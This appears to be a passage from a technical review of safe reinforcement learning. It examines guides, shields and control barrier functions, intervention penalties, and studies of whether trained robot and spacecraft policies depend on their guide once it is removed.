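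This argument fails if some state has no allowed action. Suppose an agent can either stop with nothing or collect one point and enter a state where the guide blocks every action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an intervention penalty of 1, the second choice is worth $1-0.99=0.01$, so the optimal policy takes it. A penalty of 10 would deter the agent here, but no fixed penalty is enough for every task, because discounting shrinks the penalty when the intervention comes later. If the agent reaches the blocked state 230 steps after collecting the point, the penalty of 10 is worth only 0.99 points, which is less than the point it gained.

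The most demanding condition is the small $\varepsilon$. The return can be as high as 100, so an error of 0.02 is only 0.02% of the full scale. A policy that scores 98 out of a possible 99 would normally be considered excellent, but its $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the theorem then does not rule out failure every time. The policy might have lost that point by driving a little slowly, but the bound must hold even if the whole shortfall came from dangerous proposals.

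Discounting also makes the 3 per cent less reassuring than it sounds. A policy that crashes at step 350 of every run has a discounted failure probability of just under 3 per cent.

The inequality based on blocked proposals avoids both problems. It holds without discounting for runs of any fixed length, and engineers can estimate its right-hand side from guided runs alone. If the trained policy triggers the guide in 3 out of 1,000 guided runs, removing the guide should raise the failure rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This bound seems more useful in practice than the theorem, but it is pessimistic because it counts every run with a blocked proposal as a crash.

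### Two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, as the learning algorithm. They compared SAILR with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning: constrained policy optimization (CPO); a primal-dual method that adjusts the penalty for violations during training; and a variant of the primal-dual method that filters actions with a learned estimate of danger.

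In the first task, a point-shaped robot earned rewards for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Most of the circle was therefore out of bounds. The backup policy braked until the robot stopped. The team obtained the danger estimates in three ways:

- **From data.** Neural networks learned from ten million examples of what happened when the robot took an action and then braked. The examples covered a regular grid of states and actions.
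- **From an accurate model.** The guide simulated the braking at each step.
- **From a wrong model.** The guide did the same, but with half the robot's true mass, so it expected the brakes to work twice as well as they did.

Without the guide, all three versions had higher returns and fewer violations than the comparison methods. They also violated the constraint less during training. The version that learned from data is less practical than it sounds, because collecting examples from a grid, though easy in a simulator, means deliberately starting the robot in dangerous states.

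The second task used the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that moves in a vertical plane. It earned rewards for speed and had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground. One guide was a simple rule that predicted that part's height at the next step and intervened if it would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. The other used model predictive control, planned 16 steps ahead, and estimated danger by simulating the plan. The team ran this guide with an accurate model and with one that had the wrong mass.

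All three versions had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the comparison methods, and their returns without the guide were similar to those of CPO. The simple rule allowed no violations in training, but the policy trained with it was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The policies trained with model predictive control were consistently safe without the guide.

Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple rule sometimes blocks every action. It checks only one step ahead, like the weak definition of safety that the car at 15 metres would pass, so the robot can reach a state from which no action keeps the height in range. The agent may then gain more by running fast, collecting the rewards and accepting the penalty at the end. The perfect training record is also less impressive because the simulator ended the episode as soon as this guide intervened, so the guide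 never had to rescue the robot.

Further tests support this explanation. With the simple rule, the agent learned to be safe only if the penalty was fairly large. With model predictive control, any penalty above zero was enough, as the theory predicts for a partial set. In both cases, larger penalties made the unguided policy safer and reduced its return.

The theorem does not explain the good results. The thresholds were 0.08 for the learned estimates and 0.2 for model predictive control. Multiplied by 100, they give upper limits of 8 and 20 on a probability, which can never exceed 1. The half-cheetah's penalty was only 0.1, which makes the $\varepsilon$ term ten times larger.

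A safety margin probably accounted for much of this result. The danger estimates counted actual failures and also included a penalty that rose gradually as the robot approached the limit, starting 0.5 units away for the point robot. When the team removed this margin, only the guide with the accurate model still combined safe training with a high unguided return. When the guide's model had the wrong mass, violations multiplied during training and learning became unstable.

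### Phasing out a learned guide

SAILR keeps the same guide at full strength until training ends. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Qisong Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) withdraws its guide gradually. (This is a different team from the one that trained the humanoid robots.) The guide is a learned policy, trained in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. Its only task is to move around a lot while keeping its safety costs low. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task.

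The student receives a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this bonus rises when the student is unsafe and falls as the student becomes safe. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed weight and one that shrank on a schedule, but the student learned more slowly with both.

The researchers tested two ways of sharing control. In the first, the guide acts most of the time at the start of training, and its share falls at a fixed rate. In the second, the student begins every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe step. Over ten training runs on each of three simulated navigation tasks, the second method stayed within its safety limits throughout training. The first method exceeded its limits on the two harder tasks, and its students also performed worse when tested without the guide. The researchers think these students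 got too little practice acting on their own early in training.

These limits are much looser than SAILR's. They allowed 5, 8 or 25 unsafe interactions per episode, and the guide steps in only after something unsafe has happened. That may be acceptable when the unsafe event is scraping a box, but not when it is a fall.

The comparison with an earlier method, expert guided policy optimization, is more relevant to removing the guide. In that method, an expert who already knows the task takes over when the agent becomes unsafe. Returns were high during training, but the agent never learned a safe policy of its own. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus for imitating the guide, which the earlier method lacks.

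### What later work has added

SAILR throws away everything after an intervention, which is wasteful if the backup policy often succeeds and the agent could carry on. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, keep the whole run. Their recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around its upright pose, then hands control back. The policy gradient simply skips the steps that the agent did not control:

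$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[G\,\sum_{t} m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the return of the whole run, including the recovery, and $m_t$ is 1 when the agent is in control and 0 when the recovery policy is. This is an unbiased estimate because the recovery policy doesn't depend on $\theta$. (Daneshmand and colleagues describe SAILR as training on a biased mixture of both policies' actions, but SAILR's data stop at the first intervention.)

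The formula improves the return of guided runs, so it does not by itself teach the agent to act without help. Daneshmand and colleagues also train the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only on successful recoveries. They steadily enlarge the region during training, so the agent has to handle more situations itself.

On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, their agent fell an average of 866 times in training, compared with 37,600 for ordinary PPO. Including falls from training the recovery policy cuts this 43-fold reduction to twofold. Tested with the recovery policy switched off, the agent fell 90 times, against 939 for PPO, and earned about ten times PPO's return. On a simulated Unitree Go1, also four-legged, the agent did worse without the recovery policy than with it. The recovery policy was still in control about 5 per cent of the time at the end of training, and the researchers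 treat it as a permanent fallback.

A guide can decide when to intervene by comparing the agent's action with an expert's, or by comparing the returns that the two would lead to. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) shows that comparing returns gives better guarantees for both safety and return. The bounds grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of its square, which means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. This supports SAILR's choice to judge actions by their consequences.

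*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose only goal is to avoid interventions. Its simulated spacecraft had to land, and a supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with *RLIF* (2023), a method that learns from the supervisor's interventions without a task reward, the spacecraft avoided the ground altogether. SAILR keeps the task reward, which gives the agent a reason to land. Pronovost and colleagues have no such reward, so they keep the new policy close to an earlier one that had already learned something about landing.

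SAILR also assumes someone can supply a backup policy. *RECREG* (2026) trains one alongside the task policy, and the set of states in which the agent may act freely grows as the backup policy improves. Early in training, though, the guide relies on a backup policy that is still learning to be safe. The guide in *RECREG* also stays on after training.

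## An experiment with 880 agents: do they come to depend on the guide?

In a 2022 study, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested each one with and without a guide to measure directly how much it depended on the guide. Several later experiments are relevant to the study's conclusions.

The team also wanted a fairer comparison than earlier studies had made. When they tried to reproduce earlier results, they noticed some researchers had given easier starting positions only to their safe agents, or had tuned only their own method. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when the team corrected for this.

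### Four kinds of guide

Guides for run time assurance, the usual term in aerospace, differ in how they detect danger and in how they respond to it.

A guide with an explicit safe set checks the state against a formula that engineers have worked out in advance. For the car in front of the wall, the remaining distance must be at least $v^2/(2b)$. A guide with an implicit safe set instead simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over after the proposed action, and approves the action if the simulated run stays within the limits. This kind of guide is often easier to build, but the simulation takes more computing time.

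If the action fails the check, a switching guide hands control to the backup controller, while a minimal-correction guide picks the closest safe action. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, who include three of the 2022 study's four authors, point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) that a minimal-correction guide can enforce many constraints at once. A switching guide generally handles one or a few, and may intervene unnecessarily.

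### Three tasks and five ways to train

The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. Its guide, an implicit switching guide, simulated up to 100 steps of the backup controller before allowing an action.

In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The guide enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Hamilton and colleagues tried all four kinds of guide on both tasks.

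They compared five training arrangements:

| Arrangement | Guide in training | Penalty | Action the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | Off | None | Proposed |
| No guide, violations penalized | Off | For each step that breaks a limit | Proposed |
| Guide only | On | None | Proposed |
| Guide with a penalty | On | For each step on which the guide intervenes | Proposed |
| Corrected actions | On | None | Whatever the guide let through |

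The pendulum agents used only four of these, because a violation ended the episode anyway.

The team tested each arrangement with two algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from actions its current policy has just chosen. SAC is off-policy, so it can also reuse experience from older policies. The team trained ten agents for each of 88 combinations, each with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and its random exploration. After training, each agent completed 100 test episodes with the guide and 100 without it.

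Each intervention carried a fixed penalty, however large the correction. The penalty was 1 point on the pendulum, where a step earned up to 5 points. In docking it was 0.001 points, and a successful run earned between 2 and 2.6 points.

### With the guide on and off

These are the results for PPO with the implicit switching guide, the only kind used in all three tasks. The last column gives the average number of steps on which an unguided spacecraft broke the speed limit.

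| Task | Penalty | Success, guide on | Success, guide off | Speeding steps, guide off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% | – |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% | – |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |

The pendulum result is weak evidence against dependence. The guide never intervened in the final tests of these agents, and agents that had never had a guide did equally well. Staying upright earns the most reward and is also the safest thing to do, so the agents hardly needed a guide to teach them. (With SAC and no penalty, the unguided results fit exactly one fall in 1,000 test runs.)

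In 2D docking, the agents clearly depended on the guide: their performance dropped without it, and the penalty only reduced that drop. In 3D docking with a penalty, performance did not drop.

Docking counts as success here even if the spacecraft was speeding most of the way, so anyone who wants to remove a guide has to count violations as well as successes. Judged by success alone, the 3D agents trained without a penalty also seem fairly independent, at 50 and 44 per cent, but they broke the speed limit on 152 of about 215 steps in an average unguided run. The success rates are even more misleading for the 2D agents trained with an explicit switching guide and no penalty. They docked in 85 per cent of guided runs and 83 per cent of unguided ones, yet they were speeding for two thirds of the unguided flight.

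Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the guide. Dependence was less likely when the agent was penalized for interventions, and more common with PPO than with SAC. The comparison between the algorithms is doubtful because the SAC agents almost never learned to dock, even with the guide on, so their success rate could hardly fall without it. Their scores did fall. For example, with the implicit switching guide in 2D and no penalty, the average score dropped from 0.5 in guided runs to −49 in unguided ones.

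Leaving a guide on can also make performance worse. The implicit minimal-correction guide in 3D intervened on practically every step. PPO agents from all three guided arrangements had the same average guided score to four decimal places, so the guide was in effect flying the spacecraft by itself. It docked in only 3 per cent of runs. Agents trained without a guide but with a penalty for violations docked in 80 per cent of runs on their own and in 3 per cent with this guide switched on.

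### Why the penalty worked in some cases

Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit switching guides for training. They suggest that a switching guide gives the agent more varied experience because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a minimal-correction guide steers the agent away from the boundary earlier.

Their full results suggest another explanation. In scoring the test runs, they subtracted 0.001 points for each intervention but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. The 3D agents trained with the implicit switching guide and no penalty scored −33 on average with the guide on. Interventions, crashes and flying out of bounds could account for only about 2.4 of the points lost, so nearly all the rest must come from speeding. The guide evidently did not keep these agents within the speed limit used for scoring.

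This matters because the list of rewards includes both deductions for the arrangements with a penalty. If the training program applied both, an agent whose guide let some speeding through lost at least 0.1 points per speeding step. An agent whose guide prevented all speeding lost only 0.001 per intervention. The results for the switching guides fit this well:

| Algorithm and guide | Guided score, trained without penalty | Unguided speeding steps, trained without penalty | Unguided speeding steps, trained with penalty |
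|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2D explicit | −22.5 | 155 | 1.2 |
| PPO, 2D implicit | 2.0 | 148 | 148 |
| PPO, 3D explicit | −24.5 | 134 | 1.0 |
| PPO, 3D implicit | −33.3 | 152 | 1.2 |
| SAC, 2D explicit | −14.6 | 398 | 59 |
| SAC, 2D implicit | 0.5 | 357 | 341 |
| SAC, 3D explicit | −56.3 | 479 | 36 |
| SAC, 3D implicit | −56.7 | 489 | 26 |

A strongly negative guided score means that agents sped despite the guide. In the six rows with such scores, unguided agents sped at least 85 per cent less if they had been trained with a penalty. In the two rows where the guide kept agents within the speed limit, the penalty made almost no difference.

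The results were less clear with minimal-correction guides. In 2D, PPO agents trained with these guides and no penalty scored about −18 in guided runs, so the guides did not prevent all speeding. Adding the penalty stopped the speeding with the guide on, but the agents still sped for about 155 steps once it was off. Perhaps training changed their actions just enough for the guide to hold the limit, at which point the larger deduction no longer applied.

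All this is an inference from published averages, and only the training code could confirm it. If it is right, the study contains little evidence that agents learn anything from a penalty of 0.001. That would not be surprising, because with the PPO agents' discount factor of about 0.989, an intervention on every step forever would lower an agent's discounted return by only 0.088 points. If the inference is right, the difference between 2D and 3D docking would also have more to do with how strictly each guide enforced the limit than with the number of dimensions.

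Hamilton and colleagues found that penalizing violations without any guide gave the most consistent results, and they recommend a guide with a penalty only if training has to be safe. All eight groups of PPO docking agents trained with a penalty and no guide averaged between 0.9 and 1.3 speeding steps when run without a guide, while the groups trained with a guide and a penalty averaged between 1 and 156. But the penalty for a speeding step in training without a guide was at least a hundred times as large as the penalty for an intervention in training with one. The comparison behind the recommendation therefore mixes the effect of the guide with the effect of a much smaller penalty, and the team left penalty size to future work.

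### The role of chance

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the random seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent, and other seeds would probably have produced dependence in different agents. They cite the larger standard deviations in the groups that showed dependence as evidence that the ten agents within a group differed.

For success rates, that argument doesn't work. Each test run either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation follows directly from the success rate $p$:

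$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{0.34\times0.66}\approx0.47.$$

The standard deviation would be 0.47 whether every agent docked in a third of its runs or a third of the agents always docked and the others never did. The difference matters to an engineer, because in the second case it would make sense to train several agents and keep a good one. The claim about seeds is plausible, but establishing it requires results for individual agents.

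The agents trained without a guide show more clearly how much chance affects the results. The team evidently trained a new group of ten for each kind of guide, although the guide had no effect on their training. In 2D docking with PPO and a penalty for violations, these four groups had unguided success rates of 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent, so chance alone can apparently produce a gap of 25 percentage points between groups of ten.

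The guided success rates of 92 per cent without a penalty and 73 per cent with one therefore do not show that the penalty did harm. The drop from 92 to 34 per cent when the guide is removed is more reliable, because it is much larger and compares the same ten agents.

The experiment also covered only three tasks, two of which are versions of the same one. Hamilton and colleagues chose them because they knew of no other environments that came with a guide. They ran all the tests in simulation, without sensor noise.

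### Training on corrected actions

PPO agents did worst when they learned from the guide's corrected actions, even though those are the actions they ought to take. The docking agents succeeded in at most 3 per cent of guided runs and never without the guide. On the pendulum, every guided run lasted the full 200 steps, but unguided runs lasted only 65 steps on average.

The policy gradient shows what can go wrong. Suppose the cart is 0.5 metres from the wall, and the base policy proposes moves with a mean of 0.9 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1. The guide turns practically every proposal into 0.5, and the program records that as the agent's action. Each update then shifts the mean in proportion to

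$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}=\frac{0.5-0.9}{0.01}=-40,$$

multiplied by the advantage, which is the amount by which the result beat the critic's estimate. If the advantage is positive, the mean moves towards 0.5, as it should. If it is negative, the mean moves further past the wall. The guide still returns 0.5, so the gap is now wider and the next negative advantage pushes the mean even harder. With the agent's own proposals, some actions lie above the mean and some below, so these pushes largely cancel.

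The docking agents may have run away in this way. In 2D with the explicit switching guide, their average correction was 12.8, although the thrusters accept only values from −1 to 1. The average was 0.9 for agents trained with the guide alone and 0.06 for those trained with a penalty. Hamilton and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the guide's interventions kept the agents from exploring other options.

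The problem comes from combining corrected actions with an on-policy algorithm. In their survey and comparison, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain that on-policy algorithms are designed to learn from actions chosen by their own current policy, and that corrected actions may suit off-policy algorithms better. The pendulum results are consistent with this. Agents trained on corrected actions with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, scored 984.6 with the guide and 984.5 without it.

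Gadipudi and colleagues tested implicit Q-learning, which is better suited to such data, on their robot teams. This algorithm never estimates the value of actions outside the recorded data. Its policy learns to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. Trained on corrected actions alone, the policy collided in 8 per cent of unguided episodes with three robots, compared with 98 per cent for SAC. With 16 robots, both collided in every episode, so copying corrected actions was no substitute for the practice in artificial near-collisions described earlier.

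### Tests since 2022

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied penalty size in 2024. The drone agents described earlier, which came from this study, needed a penalty weight of about 10 to fly well unguided. The team also trained agents with no guide and a penalty for violations, the arrangement that did best in the 2022 study. When tested without a guide, these agents had returns of 207 to 229, similar to or slightly higher than the earlier agents' 211. However, they broke a constraint in at least 67 per cent of their training steps, and still broke constraints in the final unguided tests.

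A large penalty doesn't always keep an agent from depending on the guide. In one experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), several agents learned a computer game, and some lost 100 points for every action the guide blocked. After 270,000 training episodes, each agent played 1,000 games with the guide and 1,000 without. All the agents did about equally well with the guide, but without it, the agent that had trained alone beat every agent that had trained with a guide, including those that had been penalized.

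Switching the guide off suddenly may be part of the difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on the guide after it is suddenly switched off. It proposes applying the guide with a probability that shrinks during training, so that the agent gradually experiences the results of its own unsafe actions. This is suitable only if those actions are undesirable but not dangerous, for example because the guide is overcautious.

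Gadipudi and colleagues found that the difficulty of the task matters too. For comparison with their own method, they trained some robot teams with a guide and the penalties from CBF-RL, the method for humanoid robots described earlier. Among robots that control their acceleration, a single unguided robot collided in at most 4 per cent of episodes, but unguided teams of three collided in 23 to 67 per cent. A penalty that works for one robot among fixed obstacles may therefore fail when the obstacles are other robots. They also tested their own method on real hardware, with up to five small quadrotors flying together without a guide. In 17 of 18 flights, all the quadrotors reached their goals without touching anything.

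In more recent work on run time assurance, some agents hardly use their guide by the end of training. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. The agents lost 100 points for every intervention, far more than they could earn in a step. With SAC, the guide intervened on 0 per cent of steps in all four simulated systems. This was still true in the most complex system, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, when the drone was 30 per cent heavier or lighter than in the guide's model.

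This is good evidence that these agents did not depend on the guide under the tested conditions. Haroon and colleagues do not treat it as a guarantee for other conditions. In another of their tests, agents balanced a pole on a cart 30 per cent lighter than the model assumed, and the guide had to intervene about 14 per cent of the time. They also report worse results without the guide, but in that experiment they also removed the penalty and apparently trained new agents, so it does not show how an agent trained with the guide performs without it.

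Hobbs and colleagues now recommend guides in training, testing and operation. They tested a neural network on a small satellite in orbit, where it steered a sensor towards its target and kept it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The flight closely matched their simulations, but they left the analysis of the guide's performance to a later paper, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the network. Lu et al. (2026) argue more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, that when a learned policy works with conventional control systems, engineers should credit any improvement to the combination.

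## A humanoid robot trained with a guide and run without it

A control barrier function, written $h$, is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The distance to an obstacle is a simple example. A guide built on such a function only limits how fast $h$ may fall; unlike MPC, it doesn't plan ahead.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a guide of this kind with reinforcement learning. At each step, the machine may use up at most a fixed share $\eta$ of its remaining margin:

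$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t).$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and an obstacle is 1 metre away, the machine must be at least 0.9 metres away after one step and at least 0.81 metres away after two. The distance can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

The guide started with a rough model of the machine, learned the model's errors from data, and estimated the remaining uncertainty. It then added enough margin to satisfy the condition with a chosen probability.

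Cheng and colleagues also wanted the guide to steer exploration. They trained a second neural network to reproduce the corrections from all earlier rounds of training, and added its output to the policy's. If the policy proposes to move the cart 0.9 metres and the guide reduces that by 0.4 metres, the second network learns to make the same reduction. The next round then starts from a proposal of about 0.5 metres, which the guide doesn't need to correct.

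In a simulated test of the method, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. It never left that range during training, although the guide's initial model overstated both its mass and its length by 40 per cent. In a typical run with the first policy, the guide held the pendulum near the edge of the range. With the last policy, the pendulum quickly moved upright and the guide made no corrections.

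In a second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. The guided agents always kept the required gap of 2 metres, while almost all trials without a guide included collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never learned to drive well, but its guided car stayed safe.

The team kept the guide in the finished controller and did not test the controller without it. The zero corrections on the pendulum suggest that the guide had become unnecessary in that run. Without the guide, the controller would still have needed the second network, because the policy alone produced only part of the proposal.

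### A correction that needs no solver

Yang and colleagues took the next step in their method, CBF-RL, which uses a barrier function in training and removes the guide afterwards. They write the condition in continuous time:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A robot that always uses its full allowance approaches the boundary ever more slowly, with $h$ shrinking as $e^{-\alpha t}$.

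If the agent's action is a velocity $v$, then $h$ changes at the rate $\nabla h^\top v$, where the gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. With $a=\nabla h$ and $b=-\alpha h$, the condition becomes a single linear inequality, $a^\top v\ge b$.

The guide needs the closest velocity to the proposal $v_p$ that satisfies this inequality. If $v_p$ satisfies it already, nothing changes. Otherwise the answer lies exactly on the boundary, where $a^\top v=b$. The shortest way there is along $a$, because any sideways movement makes the correction larger without helping to satisfy the condition. Substituting $v=v_p+\lambda a$ into $a^\top v=b$ gives $\lambda$, and therefore

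$$v_{\text{safe}}=v_p+\frac{b-a^\top v_p}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

This uses the same geometry as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Computing it takes a few multiplications, so thousands of simulated robots can use it at once.

For example, suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from an obstacle and $\alpha=1$. The gradient points away from the obstacle and has length 1, so a proposed approach at 0.5 metres per second gives $a^\top v_p=-0.5$. This is below the limit of $b=-0.2$, so the guide adds 0.3, and the robot approaches at 0.2 metres per second. A larger $\alpha$ makes the guide intervene later. With $\alpha=5$, the approach speed limit would be 1 metre per second, and the guide would leave the proposal unchanged.

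A function counts as a control barrier function only if some available action meets the condition in every safe state. Distance works for a robot that can change its velocity instantly, but it fails for the car from the first section. At 15 metres from the wall and with $\alpha=1$, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have to drop to 15 at once. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

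$$h=\text{distance}-\frac{v^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

where $b_{\max}$ is the maximum deceleration. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant and the condition holds.

### A penalty with two parts

During training, the agent also receives a penalty based on its original proposal:

$$r_{\text{CBF}}=w\Big[\min\big(a^\top v_p-b,\,0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v_p-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1\Big].$$

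The first part measures how far the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second is a penalty that depends on the size of the correction and is at most 1 before weighting. In the example, the first part is −0.3. With $\sigma=0.5$, the second is $e^{-0.36}-1\approx-0.30$.

(One version of the paper prints a maximum where the formula above has a minimum. That would pay the agent for spare margin and ignore violations, contrary to the stated purpose. Later teams that reimplemented the penalty used the minimum.)

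The two parts behave differently as the proposal approaches the limit:

| Speed above the limit (m/s) | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.0004 |
| 0.1 | −0.100 | −0.039 |
| 0.3 | −0.300 | −0.302 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.982 |

The second part has the same weakness as the squared penalties described earlier, because its slope approaches zero near the limit. The first part's slope stays constant up to the limit, so training keeps correcting proposals that are only slightly unsafe.

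The penalty was also large compared with the other rewards. Yang and colleagues gave it a weight of 100 in their navigation task, so the agent would lose about 60 points for the proposal in the example. A step at full speed towards the goal earned 20 points. A collision subtracted only 1 point, though it also ended the run, so the agent missed out on later rewards.

### The simplified robot in the theorem

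A humanoid has too many joints for anyone to write a useful barrier function for its full state. Yang and colleagues instead describe each danger with a reduced-order model, which keeps only the few variables that matter for that danger.

For obstacles, the model contains the robot's position on the floor and its horizontal velocity, and $h$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. For stairs, it contains the position of the swinging foot, and $h$ is the horizontal distance from the foot to the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The Jacobian matrix converts joint velocities into the foot's velocity.

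These models treat velocity as freely chosen and leave out balance. The guide may therefore allow a movement that keeps the foot clear of the stair but makes the robot fall. The training simulator includes the full physics, so the policy has to learn balance from the ordinary rewards.

The team's theorem deals with a narrower problem. The barrier condition applies in continuous time, whereas a simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. For a point that moves at exactly the chosen velocity, they prove that a controller which always satisfies the condition keeps

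$$h(q_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0)-\frac{\mu}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

where $q_k$ is the position after $k$ steps. The first term is the gradual shrinkage that the barrier allows. The second covers the error from treating $h$ as a straight line during each step, and $\mu$ is the largest such error in one step. Because $\mu$ shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, the whole second term disappears as the steps get shorter.

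If a robot circles just inside the edge of a round pen with a radius of 1 metre, at 1 metre per second, it moves 1 centimetre in a straight line in a step of 0.01 seconds. This carries it 0.05 millimetres further out than the straight-line approximation predicts. With $\alpha=1$, the second term is 0.05 millimetres divided by 0.01, or 5 millimetres, which is an easy margin to add to the pen.

The theorem applies to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition, which here means one running with the guide. It gives no guarantee for the learned policy once the guide is removed.

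Gadipudi and colleagues prove a result that does cover unguided runs, also for robots that set their velocity directly. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy breaks the barrier condition, in metres per second. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the robot starts in the safe set, then

$$h\ \ge\ -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every step, however long the run. The reason is that the barrier condition becomes stricter outside the safe set. At $h=-\bar\nu/\alpha$ it requires the robot to move back at a speed of $\bar\nu$, so a policy that falls short by $\bar\nu$ at least stops moving outwards. With $\alpha=1$, a policy that is never more than 0.05 metres per second too fast goes at most 5 centimetres past the boundary.

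This is much better than the accumulating errors in the imitation examples, but engineers have to know $\bar\nu$ for every state an unguided run reaches, including states the guide prevented during training. For robots with momentum, the team's corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the safety margin at their step size, so they relied on tests instead.

### One thousand test environments

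Yang and colleagues measured the separate effects of the guide and the penalty in a simulated navigation task. A round agent had to reach a goal in a square world without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with both components, with each one alone, and with neither, then tested them in 1,000 randomly generated environments.

They also repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the agent's velocity, whose typical size was 20 per cent of its top speed. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent succeeded:

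| Training | Guide on | Guide off | Guide on, disturbed | Guide off, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% | – | 87.6% |
| Guide only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% | – | 55.0% |

The guide-only policy clearly depended on the guide. It succeeded in almost every test with the guide but in fewer than four out of ten without it. Without the guide, it even did worse than the policy trained with neither component. Action aliasing would explain this, because the guide prevented the agent from experiencing the consequences of driving at obstacles, while the agent still earned points for moving towards the goal.

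The penalty removed most of the dependence on the guide. Switching off the guide still raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both the guide and the penalty from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. The team concludes that this policy performs well with or without the guide. That is fair in comparison with the other policies, but a sevenfold increase in failures is large for a machine that can hurt someone.

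Some of these failures may have been harmless, because an agent could also fail by running out of time before it reached the goal. The success rates don't separate these timeouts from other failures.

With the guide off, the policy trained with both the guide and the penalty beat the penalty-only policy by just 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points if the tests are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The penalty alone raised the success rate by 40 points over training with neither, so it evidently accounts for most of the improvement.

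Even without the guide's corrections, the penalty-only agents still benefited from its model, because the penalty comes from the same barrier function.

Under disturbances, the lead grew to 4.1 points, or about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test environments. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the results include only one success rate per method and no spread over repeated training runs. The 880-agent study found gaps of 25 points between groups trained in the same way. The untreated policy also appeared to improve under disturbances, from 51.4 to 55.0 per cent, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

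The guide mainly helped during training, when agents that used it avoided safety violations and learned faster. This protection would be valuable on a real robot, but these agents trained in a simulator, where a crash only wastes time.

The task also suited the method unusually well, because the agent could change its velocity instantly, as the guide's model assumed. Even here, the theorem doesn't quite apply. It requires a smooth barrier function, but this one is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally close. In a narrow gap, a correction away from one obstacle can also push the agent towards the other.

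### Obstacles and stairs on a real robot

The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and transferred them to the real robot without further training. The policy set targets for the 12 joints of the lower body 50 times per second.

In the first test, an operator's commands would have driven the robot into obstacles. The robot avoided them without a guide by changing its velocity. It then climbed stairs built from wooden pallets, with risers 0.14 metres high. The team also had it go up and down stairs repeatedly indoors and tested it on two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

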